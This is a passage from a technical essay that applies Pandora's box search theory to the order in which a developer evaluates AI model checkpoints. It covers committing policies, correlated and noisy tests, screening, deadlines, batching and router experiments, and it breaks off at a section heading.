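Beyhaghi and Kleinberg introduced the term "committing policy" and proved that the best such policy always earns at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff. Their proof gives each candidate a "doppelganger", a second box that is free to open and always worth the candidate's mean. Opening the doppelganger represents releasing the candidate without evaluating it, and the developer may open only one box of each pair. The problem is then to choose which boxes to open so that the best of them is as good as possible. In problems of this kind, each extra box adds less as the set grows, and an existing theorem shows that some fixed choice of boxes earns at least 1 − 1/*e*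 of what an adaptive choice earns.

For two candidates, Beyhaghi and Kleinberg raised the guarantee to 80% and thought it plausible that 80% would hold for any number of candidates. Guha and colleagues had already proved this in 2008 for candidates with finitely many possible values. Beyhaghi and Cai later extended it to all distributions, with a short proof based on the structure theorem.

The proof compares the best plan with two simpler versions of it. Let *m* be the reserve in the best plan, with mean *μ* and evaluation cost *c*, and let *t* be the probability that the plan ends by releasing *m* unexamined. The developer could change the plan in either of these ways:

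- It could always evaluate *m* before releasing it. This adds a cost of *c* whenever the original plan would have released *m* unexamined, so the expected loss is at most *tc*.
- It could never evaluate *m*. The original plan evaluates *m* only if it has switched to Pandora's rule, which has a probability of at most 1 − *t*. Even with a fallback of 0, evaluating *m* would add only *μ* − *c*, so the expected loss is at most (1 − *t*)(*μ* − *c*).

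Neither version can beat the best committing policy. Let *V* be the payoff of the best plan and *U* that of the best committing policy. Averaging the two versions, with a weight of 1 − *t* on always evaluating *m* and *t* on never evaluating it, gives

*U* ≥ *V* − *t*(1 − *t*)*c* − *t*(1 − *t*)(*μ* − *c*) = *V* − *t*(1 − *t*)*μ*.

A policy that reserves *m* earns at least *μ*, so *U* is at least *μ*, and therefore

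*U* ≥ *V* / (1 + *t*(1 − *t*)).

The product *t*(1 − *t*) is never more than ¼, so *U* is at least 0.8*V*. The preprint by Beyhaghi and Cai uses the payoff of Pandora's rule instead of *μ* as an upper bound on the loss from never evaluating *m*. That upper bound can be too low, but using *μ* corrects the error and still shows that *U* is at least 0.8*V*.

The argument assumes that no candidate is worth less than the initial fallback of 0, but the bound holds without this assumption. A risk of harm increases the loss from never evaluating *m* and reduces the loss from always evaluating it, and the two effects cancel in the average. The percentages are shares of the improvement over the initial fallback, so a developer should set the value of its current model to 0 before applying them.

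### How much committing loses

Committing policies cannot guarantee more than 80%. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg show this with two candidates, a coin flip and a long shot. The coin flip is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and is free to evaluate. In one version of their example, the long shot has a 1% chance of being worth 100, is otherwise worthless, and costs 0.495 to evaluate.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
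|---|---|
| Evaluate the coin flip, then release the long shot unexamined if the result is 0 or evaluate it if the result is 1 | 1.2475 |
| Follow Pandora's rule | 1 |
| Reserve the long shot | 1 |
| Reserve the coin flip | 1 |

The long shot's backup value is 0.5, halfway between the coin flip's two possible values. Evaluating the long shot wastes money if the coin flip is worth 0, but if it is worth 1, releasing the long shot unexamined risks giving up that value of 1. A committing policy must decide how to treat the long shot before it has the coin flip's result. All three earn about 80.2% of the best payoff, and the share approaches 80% as the long shot's prize gets larger and less likely.

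The loss is much smaller in the other examples so far:

| Candidates | Best committing policy | Best plan | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 7.70 | 7.70 | 100% |
| G, H and K | 5.45 | 5.45 | 100% |
| A, B and C | 2.713 | 2.754 | 98.5% |
| A and B | 2.563 | 2.625 | 97.6% |
| Candidates 1, 2 and 3 | 0.531 | 0.584 | 90.9% |
| Coin flip and long shot | 1.000 | 1.248 | 80.2% |

These cases are atypical. Most come from papers that set out to show how Pandora's rule can fail, so they may overstate the usual loss. The theorems don't establish an average loss either, because they concern only the worst case.

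The formula with *t* shows when a large loss is possible. The guarantee falls to 80% only if the best plan has an even chance of releasing its reserve unexamined. If that chance is 10% or 90%, the best committing policy earns at least 92% of the best payoff. For A, B and C, the chance is one in three, which guarantees about 82%, though the policy actually earns 98.5%.

A developer with few candidates can calculate the loss by solving the problem exactly. With many candidates, it can compare the *n* + 1 committing policies and use the best one, which guarantees at least 80% of the best plan's expected value. Guha and colleagues describe an intermediate option for candidates that all cost the same to evaluate, which may be realistic for checkpoints of one model. With this method, more computing time gives a better guarantee.

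### Local hedging

Comparing all the committing policies becomes impractical when the searcher must choose several items, because the number of sets of reserves grows quickly. Scully and Doval propose local hedging, which makes a random commitment for each item separately. They designed it for a buyer who wants to minimise the price paid plus all inspection costs.

Suppose an item has a mean price *μ* and an inspection cost *c*. Its reservation price *r* is the price of an alternative at which the buyer would be indifferent between taking the alternative and inspecting the item. If *r* is below *μ*, local hedging works as follows:

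- The buyer calculates a hedging probability, *p* = (*μ* − *r*) / (*μ* − *r* + *cr*/*μ*).
- With probability *p*, it commits to inspecting the item before buying it. Otherwise, it commits to never inspecting the item and treats its price as *μ*.
- After doing this for every item, it applies Pandora's rule, with the lowest reservation price first.

If *r* is at least *μ*, inspection is never worthwhile and the buyer sets *p* to 0.

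For example, suppose an item's price is equally likely to be 4 or 16 and inspection costs 1. The mean price is 10 and the reservation price is 6, so the hedging probability is 4/4.6, or about 87%. The buyer usually commits to inspecting this item because finding out that the price is low could save a lot of money.

A buyer that commits to not inspecting may miss a low price, and one that commits to inspecting may pay for information it doesn't need. The formula for *p* balances the upper bounds on these two losses. Scully and Doval show that, whatever the alternative costs, hedging on an item is at least as good as acting optimally with that item's price and inspection cost both multiplied by some factor. The factor is about 1.09 for the item above and never more than 4/3.

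Replacing the items one at a time then shows that the total expected cost is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. The same bound holds when the buyer needs several items, such as links to connect a network, provided a greedy method would find the cheapest set if all prices were known.

The 4/3 guarantee doesn't apply to a developer that wants to maximise value. The proof relies on prices never being negative, so an item's reservation price can't be lower than its inspection cost. Nothing similar limits how far a candidate's reservation value can exceed its mean and its evaluation cost. C, for instance, has a mean of 1.01 and a reservation value of 5, and a rarer and larger prize would widen the gap. Scully and Doval find that their method then guarantees only half of the best payoff, which a developer could also guarantee by tossing a coin to decide between always evaluating and never evaluating.

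Later work has improved the guarantees for choosing several candidates. Scully and Doval report that *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) achieves 58.2% of the best value under a broad class of constraints, including the choice of a fixed number of candidates. *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (Chawla, Christou and Dang, 2025) improves the bounds further by relating the problem to one in which information is free.

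*Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* also considers whether to do a full inspection immediately or take a cheaper look first and then decide whether to continue. Even when evaluation is mandatory, a developer would face this choice if it could skip a screening test and go straight to the full evaluation. In one example, the best plan is to wait for another result before choosing, which has an expected cost of 15/8, while committing in advance costs 2. A well-chosen commitment costs at most about 1.62 times as much as the best plan.

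## Where real checkpoints depart from the model

Pandora's rule assumes that candidates are independent, that an evaluation reveals a candidate's exact value, that the developer can run as many evaluations as it is willing to pay for, and that it knows the distribution of each candidate's value in advance. All four conditions rarely hold for real checkpoints. Weitzman warned that the rule's optimality "depends more crucially than might be supposed" on his simplifying assumptions.

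Some of the departures he listed matter little here. If evaluation costs vary at random, independently of everything else, the developer can use the average cost. His list also includes searches in which earlier options disappear, but a developer can keep a checkpoint for as long as it likes.

Other departures from the model could also change the order of evaluation. A risk-averse developer would lean towards safer candidates, which weakens the case for trying long shots early. Weitzman also considered a searcher that collects some reward before the search ends. Such a developer could release an interim model while it evaluates others, so it might start with a cheap, low-risk candidate that it doesn't expect to keep. He also left out new opportunities that arrive during the search, such as the checkpoints that an ongoing training run constantly produces.

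### Checkpoints that share strengths and faults

Two checkpoints from the same run are so similar that a fault in one is probably in the other too. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a box whose reward is highly correlated with the rest, because opening it also provides information about them. He saw no simple way to turn this into a rule.

Suppose evaluation is mandatory, the fallback is worth 0, and the developer has a large model, L, and a small one, M. L costs 1 to evaluate and has a 20% chance of being worth 10. M costs 0.1 to evaluate and has a 20% chance of being worth 2. Otherwise, each is worth 0. The reservation values are 5 for L and 1.5 for M.

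| | Expected payoff from evaluating L first | Expected payoff from evaluating M first |
|---|---|---|
| L and M are independent | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| L and M succeed or fail together | 1.00 | 1.70 |

The second row could describe two models that use the same new training method, which either works or doesn't. M is then a cheap test of the method, and the developer evaluates L only if M succeeds.

Each candidate has the same distribution and cost in both rows, so no score based on those alone can give the right order in both. Vu and colleagues prove a similar result for staged searches. They also describe two candidates that depend on a common hidden state. As that state becomes more likely, the best candidate to start with switches three times.

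Updating the distributions and recalculating the reservation values after each result doesn't fix the first choice. L still has the higher reservation value at the start, so the developer earns 1.00 instead of 1.70. The loss would be far worse if L's evaluation cost 1.998 and a successful M were worth only 0.01. The developer would still start with L and earn 0.002, while starting with M would earn about 1.50.

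The recalculated rule does have guarantees when the searcher wants to minimise a price plus the cost of searching. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019), in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, gave the first guarantee for correlated boxes. Their method costs at most 9.22 times as much as the best plan that fixes its order in advance but can stop at any point. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, improved on this by recalculating reservation values after each opening, in two versions:

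- If the searcher updates only on the fact that it has not yet stopped, the factor is 4.428.
- If it updates on the exact value it has found, the factor is 5.828.

These are worst-case limits, so the smaller number doesn't mean a searcher should ignore exact results. But a searcher can learn the simpler version from a number of past examples that grows only polynomially with the number of boxes, whereas Gergatsouli and Tzamos say the version with exact updates is impossible to learn from examples.

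Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, reduced the factor to 4, which no efficient method can beat unless P = NP. Their leading example is a company planning its next language model. It must choose an architecture and a post-training method, can test combinations on a small scale, and wants to release the model as early as possible. If one combination does badly, others with the same architecture probably will too. A factor of 4 is a weak guarantee for such a company, because if the best fixed order would lead to a release after three months on average, the guarantee allows an average of twelve.

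A plan that also adapts its order could do much better than any fixed one. The first few results might reveal which later box is best, but Chawla and colleagues point out that a searcher could learn such a pattern from past examples only if the same combinations of results kept recurring. Even when the searcher knows the joint distribution, computing a good plan may be too hard. Bansal and colleagues report that *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) linked this problem to Uniform Decision Tree, the problem of identifying which of several equally likely possibilities is true with as few tests as possible. Nobody knows whether an efficient method can always come within a constant factor of the best plan for either problem.

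None of these guarantees carries over to a developer that maximises value minus cost. Chawla and colleagues show that, for this objective, no efficient method can guarantee any constant fraction of what the best fixed set of evaluations would earn. The difficulty is that value and cost may nearly cancel. A plan that finds a model worth 100 and spends 99 has a payoff of 1, and spending 1% more would reduce that payoff to 0.01.

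Ranking still works approximately if candidates are only weakly related. Vu and colleagues consider how much one result can change the value that each of the other candidates would have if it were the only one available. If the expected total change is never more than ε, and the candidates have *H* evaluation stages between them, recalculating reservation values after every result loses at most 2*H*ε compared with the best plan. With five single-stage candidates and an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1. When L and M succeed or fail together, ε is about 2.1 and the bound is about 8.3, which is more than the best plan earns. Checkpoints from one run are probably closer to L and M than to the weakly related candidates.

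Pandora's rule can still be optimal for correlated checkpoints if each one's value is a shared amount, which depends on the run, plus an independent amount of its own. Once the developer knows the shared amount, it can add it to every reservation value. The order doesn't change, and the rule is optimal from then on. A developer that can measure a run's general quality cheaply could therefore do that first and then rank the checkpoints.

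### Noisy results

Test scores depend on which questions the developer asks, who grades the answers and how the model happens to respond, so an evaluation doesn't reveal a candidate's exact value. Pandora's rule is still optimal if candidates are independent and the developer can evaluate each one only once. The developer just calculates the reservation value with *m*, the candidate's expected value given its evaluation result, in place of the true value *x*. This works because the developer cares about average payoff, and *m* is the average payoff it can expect from releasing the candidate.

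Suppose a candidate's value is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the test adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*. After a score of *t*, the developer should expect a value of

*m* = *μ* + *k*(*t* − *μ*), where *k* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²).

The noisier the test, the closer *k* is to 0 and the more the developer should discount an unusual score. Before the evaluation, *m* has a standard deviation of *σ*√*k*, which is smaller than *σ*. Noise therefore narrows the range of conclusions the developer might reach, which lowers the reservation value.

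This can change the order. In the following example, each evaluation costs 0.1:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Test error | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental checkpoint, exact test | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Experimental checkpoint, noisy test | 10 | 2 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Familiar checkpoint, exact test | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11.9 |

The developer should evaluate the experimental checkpoint first if its test is exact, but the familiar one first if that test is noisy.

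Noise also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the developer evaluates five experimental checkpoints with the noisy test and picks the one with the highest score. On average, that score is 13.3, but the checkpoint's true value is 11.6. With twenty checkpoints, the figures are 15.3 and 12.6. The test's errors average zero across all checkpoints, but the highest of several scores is likely to belong to a checkpoint whose score was too high by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

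If all the checkpoints have the same prior distribution and take the same test, the highest scorer is still the best choice. The error matters when the developer compares the score with something else:

- If its current model is worth 12, a checkpoint that scores 13 looks like an improvement, but the developer should expect a value of 11.5 and keep the current model.
- If a checkpoint scores 12.5 and another experimental checkpoint is still unevaluated, the score exceeds the remaining reservation value of 11.5, so the search seems to be over. The expected value is only 11.25, so the developer should continue.

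Using *m* instead of the raw score corrects both mistakes if the developer has the right mean and variances. It can't correct for a fault that the test misses in every candidate, because that error doesn't average out.

A developer can reduce noise by repeating a test, but this brings back the difficulty of optional evaluation. After one run, the developer could release the checkpoint or run the test again, which might change the decision. Whether the second run is worthwhile depends on how close the checkpoint's expected value is to the fallback, so a fixed score per candidate is no longer enough in general.

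### A cheap screen before the full evaluation

Developers often start with a cheap screening test, as the developers of Paritok-4B did. If every candidate must pass through the same stages, Pandora's rule still works with a reservation value for each stage. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) studied the case where the searcher can also skip the screening test and go straight to the full evaluation, which is still required before release.

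A developer that ignores a useful screen can lose the entire payoff from its search. In one of the paper's examples, many identical candidates each have an even chance of being worth 110 and are otherwise worthless. A full evaluation costs 100, so without a screen no candidate is worth evaluating. If a screen that costs almost nothing reveals which candidates are good, the developer can screen until it finds one, which takes two attempts on average, and then pay for one full evaluation, for a payoff of nearly 10.

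But always using the screen is also wrong. In another of their examples, a candidate has a 1% chance of being exceptional, in which case it is worth 2. Otherwise it is average, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The full evaluation costs 1/3. The screen costs 1/300 and shows only whether the candidate is exceptional.

| Fallback | Gain from evaluating fully at once | Gain from screening first |
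|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 0.178 |
| 1 | −0.323 | 0.003 |

With a fallback of 0, even an average candidate is worth evaluating, so screening first wastes money. With a fallback of 1, only an exceptional candidate is worth evaluating, so the developer should screen first. No fixed scores for screening and evaluating can produce both choices, for the same reason that no index works under optional evaluation. Aouad and colleagues also prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard.

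Much of the ranking still applies. Each candidate has one threshold for a full evaluation and another for a screen. The developer should stop exactly when the value of its best option is at least as high as every remaining threshold. Otherwise, if the highest remaining threshold is for a full evaluation, it should carry out that evaluation. The choice can be difficult only when the highest threshold is for a screen.

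The problem has a simple solution when candidates are identical, each either succeeds or fails, and the screen sorts them into promising and unpromising. The developer fully evaluates each promising candidate as soon as it finds one, and leaves the unpromising ones until last or drops them. It screens while the number of unexamined candidates is above a threshold, then fully evaluates any still unexamined without screening them. Screening is therefore most useful when there are many similar candidates, as there may be near the end of a training run.

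A developer can also decide in advance which candidates to screen and then follow the thresholds. The best such plan earns at least 63% of the best possible payoff, and it did far better in tests on artificial problems. Aouad and colleagues randomly generated values and costs for sets of two to nine candidates, small enough for a computer to find the optimal plan exactly. The best committed plan averaged at least 99.9% of the optimal payoff for every number of candidates, and its worst result was 93%. Always taking the action with the highest threshold, without committing in advance, averaged 98.7% with two candidates. The worst result for this rule was 60.5% with two candidates and 99.1% with nine. Because the values and costs were random, these figures may not match a real release.

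### When there is no time to evaluate every candidate

Weitzman pointed out that his rule can fail if the searcher is allowed to open only some of the boxes. In his example, the department should research omega first if it can research alpha afterwards, but alpha if it can research only one.

The same thing happens with A, B and C under mandatory evaluation. C comes first when the developer can evaluate all three. If it has time for only two, evaluating C and then A earns 2.44 on average, while evaluating A and then B earns 2.56. C is a good first choice only because the developer can still evaluate both A and B if C fails, so with a limit of two it shouldn't evaluate C at all.

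Weitzman suggested choosing which boxes to consider and then applying his rule to that list. He called the first step "an involved permutational exercise". But a fixed list isn't always best. Suppose evaluations are free, there is time for only two, and the developer has three candidates:

- a coin flip, which is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing
- a safe candidate, which is certain to be worth 3
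- a long shot, which has a one-in-five chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worthless.

The developer should evaluate the coin flip first. If it is worth 6, the developer should try the long shot next, since it can still release the coin flip if the long shot fails. If the coin flip is worth nothing, the developer should use its last evaluation on the safe candidate, which it can't release without evaluating. This plan yields 4.9 on average, compared with 4.5 for the best fixed pair.

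Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, prove that the gap can be larger. They allow one evaluation per round and give each candidate a deadline, so giving every candidate the same deadline limits the total number of evaluations. Even with equal deadlines, no method that fixes its order in advance can guarantee more than about 77.8% of the best payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Chen, Beil and Duenyas studied a buyer that investigates how to reduce its suppliers' costs, and found conditions under which Pandora's rule stays optimal despite a limit.

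Pandora's order can be almost worthless when candidates have different evaluation deadlines. This might happen if the specialists who can test one model are available only this week. In one version of Qin and colleagues' example, the urgent candidate has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1. The second candidate has the same chance of being worth 100 but is otherwise worth nothing, and it costs slightly less to evaluate. Its reservation value is 1.01 and the urgent candidate's is 1, so Pandora's rule evaluates the second candidate first, misses the urgent one's deadline and earns about 0.01 on average. Starting with the urgent candidate earns about 1.

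Qin and colleagues give a method that always earns at least half of the best payoff. It sets a common threshold and scores each candidate by the expected amount by which its capped value exceeds that threshold. It then finds the schedule with the highest total score among those that meet every deadline. The searcher accepts or rejects each candidate immediately after evaluating it. Reservation values still determine the capped values, but they no longer determine the order of evaluation.

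### Evaluating candidates in batches

A developer may prefer to evaluate several candidates at once, to save time or to share the cost of setting up a test. But Dughmi and colleagues show that grouping candidates in order of reservation value can fail completely. In their example, each batch holds at most two candidates and costs 10 to set up:

| | Long shot | Decoy | Safe candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
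| Value (probability) | 100 (0.1), 0 (0.9) | 100 (1) | 9 (1) |
| Evaluation cost | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| Reservation value | 90 | 9 | 8 |

No candidate is worth a batch of its own. Pairing the decoy with either neighbour in the ranking loses 2. The only profitable batch pairs the long shot with the safe candidate, at the opposite end of the ranking, and earns 6.1 on average. It is profitable because the safe candidate is a cheap fallback if the long shot fails, and the two share one set-up cost.

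The developer may also gain by choosing later batches after seeing earlier results. In another example, this raises the expected payoff from 2.232 to 2.28. Still, some fixed set of batches always earns at least half as much as the best adaptive plan. The developer can treat each of those batches as a single candidate and apply Pandora's rule to them.

The ranking rule still holds in full if the developer can draw a new, independent result from the same source as often as it likes. The developer should then repeat the batch with the highest reservation value until a result is good enough. Training the same design again from a new random starting point might give such a result, but evaluating a saved checkpoint again would not, because the checkpoint's value stays the same.

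### When the distributions are unknown

A developer needs a distribution for each candidate before it can calculate a reservation value. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) consider a searcher that knows only the cost of opening each box and that each box contains either a fixed prize or nothing. The boxes' contents may be correlated in any way. Auster and Che assume that the searcher minimises its greatest possible regret, which is the difference between its payoff and that of someone who knew what was in every box. If it planned for the lowest possible payoff instead, it would never open a box, because every box might be empty.

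With a single candidate that is worth either 10 or nothing and costs 1 to evaluate, skipping the evaluation causes a regret of 9 if the candidate is good, and evaluating it causes a regret of 1 if it is worthless. Evaluating it with 90% probability makes the expected regret 0.9 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case expected regret the developer can achieve.

With several candidates, the worst case has at most one prize, so the searcher's main fear is looking in the wrong place. Auster and Che show that the searcher should divide the boxes into blocks with similar costs and start with the cheapest block. At each block, it either stops or opens the boxes in random order until it finds the prize. Checkpoints of one model are likely to have similar evaluation costs, so the rule would put them in one block and not rank them. If there are enough checkpoints with nearly equal costs, the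 searcher will almost never start.

A developer with records of earlier models can use them to estimate how valuable new candidates are likely to be. For independent candidates, Beyhaghi and Cai report a result by Fu and Lin that the number of past examples needed to come within ε of the best payoff grows roughly as *n*/ε² for *n* candidates. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, five candidates and an ε of 0.1, this is about 500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Few developers have released that many models. They may have saved thousands of checkpoints, but those from the same run are not independent examples.

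A developer could also learn how observable features predict a candidate's reservation value. Beyhaghi and Cai describe work by Atsidakou and colleagues on a searcher that faces a new set of boxes in every round. If the features are informative enough, the searcher's average loss per round falls towards zero as it gains experience. That searcher minimises a price plus search costs, but a developer could apply the same idea by comparing past models' scores on quick benchmarks with their results in full evaluations. Repeated tests of one model would show how noisy an evaluation is, and comparing checkpoints within and across runs would show how strongly their values are correlated.

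Reservation values can depend heavily on rare successes, whose probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. C has a 5% chance of being worth 10, so a record of 20 similar candidates would have a 36% chance of containing no successes. If the developer estimated C's chance at 3%, C's reservation value would fall from 5 to about 1.79, low enough that its middle value of 1.8 also counts in the calculation, and C would move from first place to last. C should be evaluated first only if its chance of success is above about 4.2%, and 20 past examples are too few to determine whether it is.

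However, mistakes near that boundary have little effect. If C's true chance were 4%, A should go first, but starting with C would reduce the expected payoff by only 0.0025.

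## Experiments with Pandora policies

Pandora's rule needs distributions that a developer can only estimate, so its usefulness depends on how well it performs when the estimates are imperfect. Fisch and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it on choosing which of several AI models should answer a particular question, a smaller decision than a release. Engineers call a system that makes this choice a router. Stronger models cost more to run, and no model is best on every question.

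### Choosing a model for each question

A model's reward on a question is the correctness of its answer minus a charge for using the model. The router first predicts each model's reward by averaging the model's rewards on the three most similar questions in a set of past ones. It can then use more compute to get a more accurate prediction from a small language model trained for the purpose. It can also choose a model based on the first prediction alone, so this is a case of optional evaluation.

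| | Maths | Retrieval | EmbedLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to choose from | 2 | 3 | over 100 |
| Basis of the costly prediction | the question and the first 20 tokens of the model's reasoning | the question and any documents the model would be given | the question |
| Mean squared error, cheap prediction | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.266 |
| Mean squared error, costly prediction | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.198 |

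The maths test pairs a small model with a larger one that has a penalty of 0.66, so the larger one is worth using only when it is likely to be right and the small one wrong. In the retrieval test, a model answers factual questions either from memory or, with a penalty of 0.05, using documents from Wikipedia or PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In the test on EmbedLLM, a public benchmark of open models, each model's penalty is proportional to its size.

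Before paying for a costly prediction, the router treats its result as normally distributed, with a mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* fitted to a separate set of calibration questions. The expected improvement over a fallback *y* is then

(*μ* − *y*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *y*)/*σ*.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and *φ* is its density. Setting this expression equal to the price of the prediction gives the reservation value, and the mirror-image equation gives the backup value. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a price of 0.01, the two values are about 0.93 and 0.07, respectively. The prediction is worth the most, about 0.12, when the fallback is also 0.5.

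The router then simulates every committing policy 100 times with random draws from the fitted distributions and follows the one with the highest average payoff.

Fisch and colleagues depart from the theory in one respect, by valuing the reserve at its backup value instead of its mean. Suppose the reserve has a mean of 0.5 and a backup value of 0.4, and the costly prediction for another model is 0.45. The router picks the other model, although the reserve's mean is higher. If the models were independent and the fitted distributions correct, using the mean could never do worse. In the experiments, the backup value did slightly better, presumably because it offsets some error in the fitted model. At low prices, using the backup value makes the router less likely to hold a model in reserve.

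Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so the router also estimates how strongly the models' results are correlated. After each costly prediction, it updates the distributions for the other models and recalculates their reservation values. Suppose two models' results each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. If the first result is 0.2 below its mean, the second's mean falls by 0.16 and its standard deviation falls to 0.18. As with L and M, updating afterwards doesn't help the router choose which prediction to buy first.

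### What the router gained

Fisch and colleagues scored each policy by adding its regret to the money spent on costly predictions, so lower scores are better. Regret is the average gap between the chosen model's reward and that of the model that turned out best. They repeated each test at a range of prices, from 0.0015 to 0.068 for maths and retrieval and from 0.00001 to 0.3 for EmbedLLM, and averaged the results.

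| Rule for buying costly predictions | Maths | Retrieval | EmbedLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy none | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Buy all | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Buy for the two models with the best cheap predictions | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.438 |
| Buy each with probability ½ | 0.127 | 0.151 | 1.390 |
| Buy at random, as many as the Pandora router | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.438 |
| Buy for close contenders, as many as the Pandora router | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
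| Pandora router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The Pandora router lowers the total by about 10% in maths, 21% in retrieval and 2% on EmbedLLM compared with buying no predictions. It buys an average of 0.58 predictions per question in maths, 1.4 in retrieval and 3.7 on EmbedLLM. In retrieval, it chooses almost as well as a router that buys every prediction, with a regret of 0.091 against 0.084, and spends less than half as much. At higher prices, most of its saving over a router that must evaluate a model before choosing it comes from questions on which it buys nothing.

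A much simpler rule ties with the Pandora router in maths and trails it by only 0.003 on EmbedLLM. It buys predictions where another model's initial prediction is close to the best one. The tie in maths is largely to be expected, because with only two models, fixing the number of purchases leaves little to decide. The simple rule also takes that number from the Pandora router, so it is not a complete substitute. Still, in two of the three tests, the number of predictions bought mattered more than the exact method of choosing them.

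Close contenders are good candidates to evaluate here because an evaluation is most valuable when the fallback equals the candidate's mean, and every candidate's value lies in a narrow range. The rule would do badly with A, B and C because C's mean is far below A's, so it would evaluate C last.

Buying predictions at random is worse than buying none in all three tests. If the random rule buys any predictions for a question, it must choose among the models it checked, so it can end up with a poor model because it happened to check that one.

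The averages also hide cases where the Pandora router lost. It was significantly better than every alternative in only one of the 31 combinations of test and price, maths at the highest price. The close-contenders rule was significantly best in two others, and buying nothing in two more. Even the router's one clear win owes little to Pandora's rule. At that price, the two rules that copy its number of purchases score exactly the same as buying nothing, which implies that the router also bought almost nothing. Its advantage, 0.109 against 0.117, must come mainly from how it refits the cheap predictions.

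The normal distribution fit the results only roughly. About 68% of results would fall within one standard deviation of the mean if the fit were exact, but the actual share ranged from 59% in retrieval to 78% in maths. A more flexible model improved the fit somewhat without lowering the totals.

Fisch and colleagues also tried a market version, in which a model's owner sees a posted price for the right to answer a question and can pay for a better prediction before accepting. The owner follows the three-region rule for a single candidate, with the price as the fallback. This worked well when the price reflected accurate predictions for the rival models. When the price reflected only cheap predictions, paying for a better one increased the owner's profit at most price levels but made the overall choice of models worse in retrieval and on EmbedLLM. A team that pays to evaluate its own candidate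 could similarly benefit while making its company's overall choice worse.

### Tuning expensive systems

Xie and colleagues proposed using the reservation value in Bayesian optimisation and tested the idea. After trying a setting, their method recalculates the reservation value of every untried setting and tries the one with the highest value next. As in the router, the result for one setting changes the predictions for others, but the method calculates reservation values without accounting for future changes of this kind.

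Xie and colleagues gave their searchers a fixed budget, so the method multiplies each cost by a number λ that represents how scarce the budget is. They prove that some λ makes the rule optimal when the options are independent and the limit is on average spending. In the experiments, they either fixed λ at 0.0001 or started it at 0.1 and halved it whenever Pandora's stopping rule would have ended the search.

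The reservation value is much less sensitive to cost than a ratio such as expected improvement per unit of cost. For a setting with a standard deviation of 1 and a cost of 0.0001 after multiplying by λ, the reservation value is about 3.4 above the mean. Increasing the cost tenfold lowers that to about 2.7 but cuts the ratio by 90%.

Xie and colleagues ran most comparisons 16 times with different random seeds:

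- On random functions with 8 adjustable settings, the new method was about as good as the best alternatives. With 16 settings, it clearly beat methods that plan several tests ahead. With 32 settings and equal costs, no method did better than testing at random.
- On two problems based on applications, pest control with 25 settings and landing a simulated spacecraft with 12, the fixed-λ version matched or beat every alternative.
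- On a robot-pushing problem with 14 settings, methods based on expected improvement did best and the fixed-λ version did poorly. It also lost on a standard test function with few local peaks.

The paper suggests that the method may explore too widely when a problem has fewer peaks than its statistical model predicts. It should do best when the main choice is between distant options that reveal little about each other. Checkpoints from one training run may be closer to the cases where the method lost, since neighbouring checkpoints are similar and quality often changes gradually. Choosing between models trained with different methods is a more promising use.

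Later work has added more theory than evidence about real training. Vu and colleagues note that when options are correlated, the matching stopping rule is guaranteed only to do no worse than stopping after one evaluation. In their experiments on staged searches, they checked the formulas against exact calculations for known distributions and did no training runs.

### Learning the distributions by searching

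A searcher that doesn't know the distributions can learn them by searching repeatedly. In *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Hu and Ghuge (2026) simulated this under mandatory evaluation. In every round, the searcher faced the same boxes with freshly drawn contents and saw only what was in the boxes it opened.

If the searcher simply applies Pandora's rule to the results so far, a box that gives a few poor results may drop so far down the order that the searcher never opens it again and never corrects an estimate that is too low. Hu and Ghuge therefore adjust each estimated distribution upwards before they calculate reservation values, with larger adjustments when there are fewer observations.

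In the first experiments, each box had four possible values, and the three positive ones were very unlikely. With 500 boxes, each was empty at least 97% of the time. Measured against a searcher that knew the distributions, the adjusted method had lost about 72% less than an earlier learning method after 640,000 rounds. It also beat the unadjusted estimates at every number of boxes tested. But when the boxes' values varied continuously, the unadjusted estimates did best in every case. The optimistic adjustment seems to help when successes are so rare that a short record can easily miss them.

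Neither method would learn quickly enough for releases. Hu and Ghuge prove that the total loss over *T* rounds with *n* boxes grows roughly as √(*nT*), and that no method can do much better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per round is about √(*n*/*T*). For five candidates, this agrees with Fu and Lin's figure of about 500 past examples. After 20 rounds the average loss would still be about 0.5, and a developer's candidates would probably have changed by then.

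### Whether people and AI agents follow the rule

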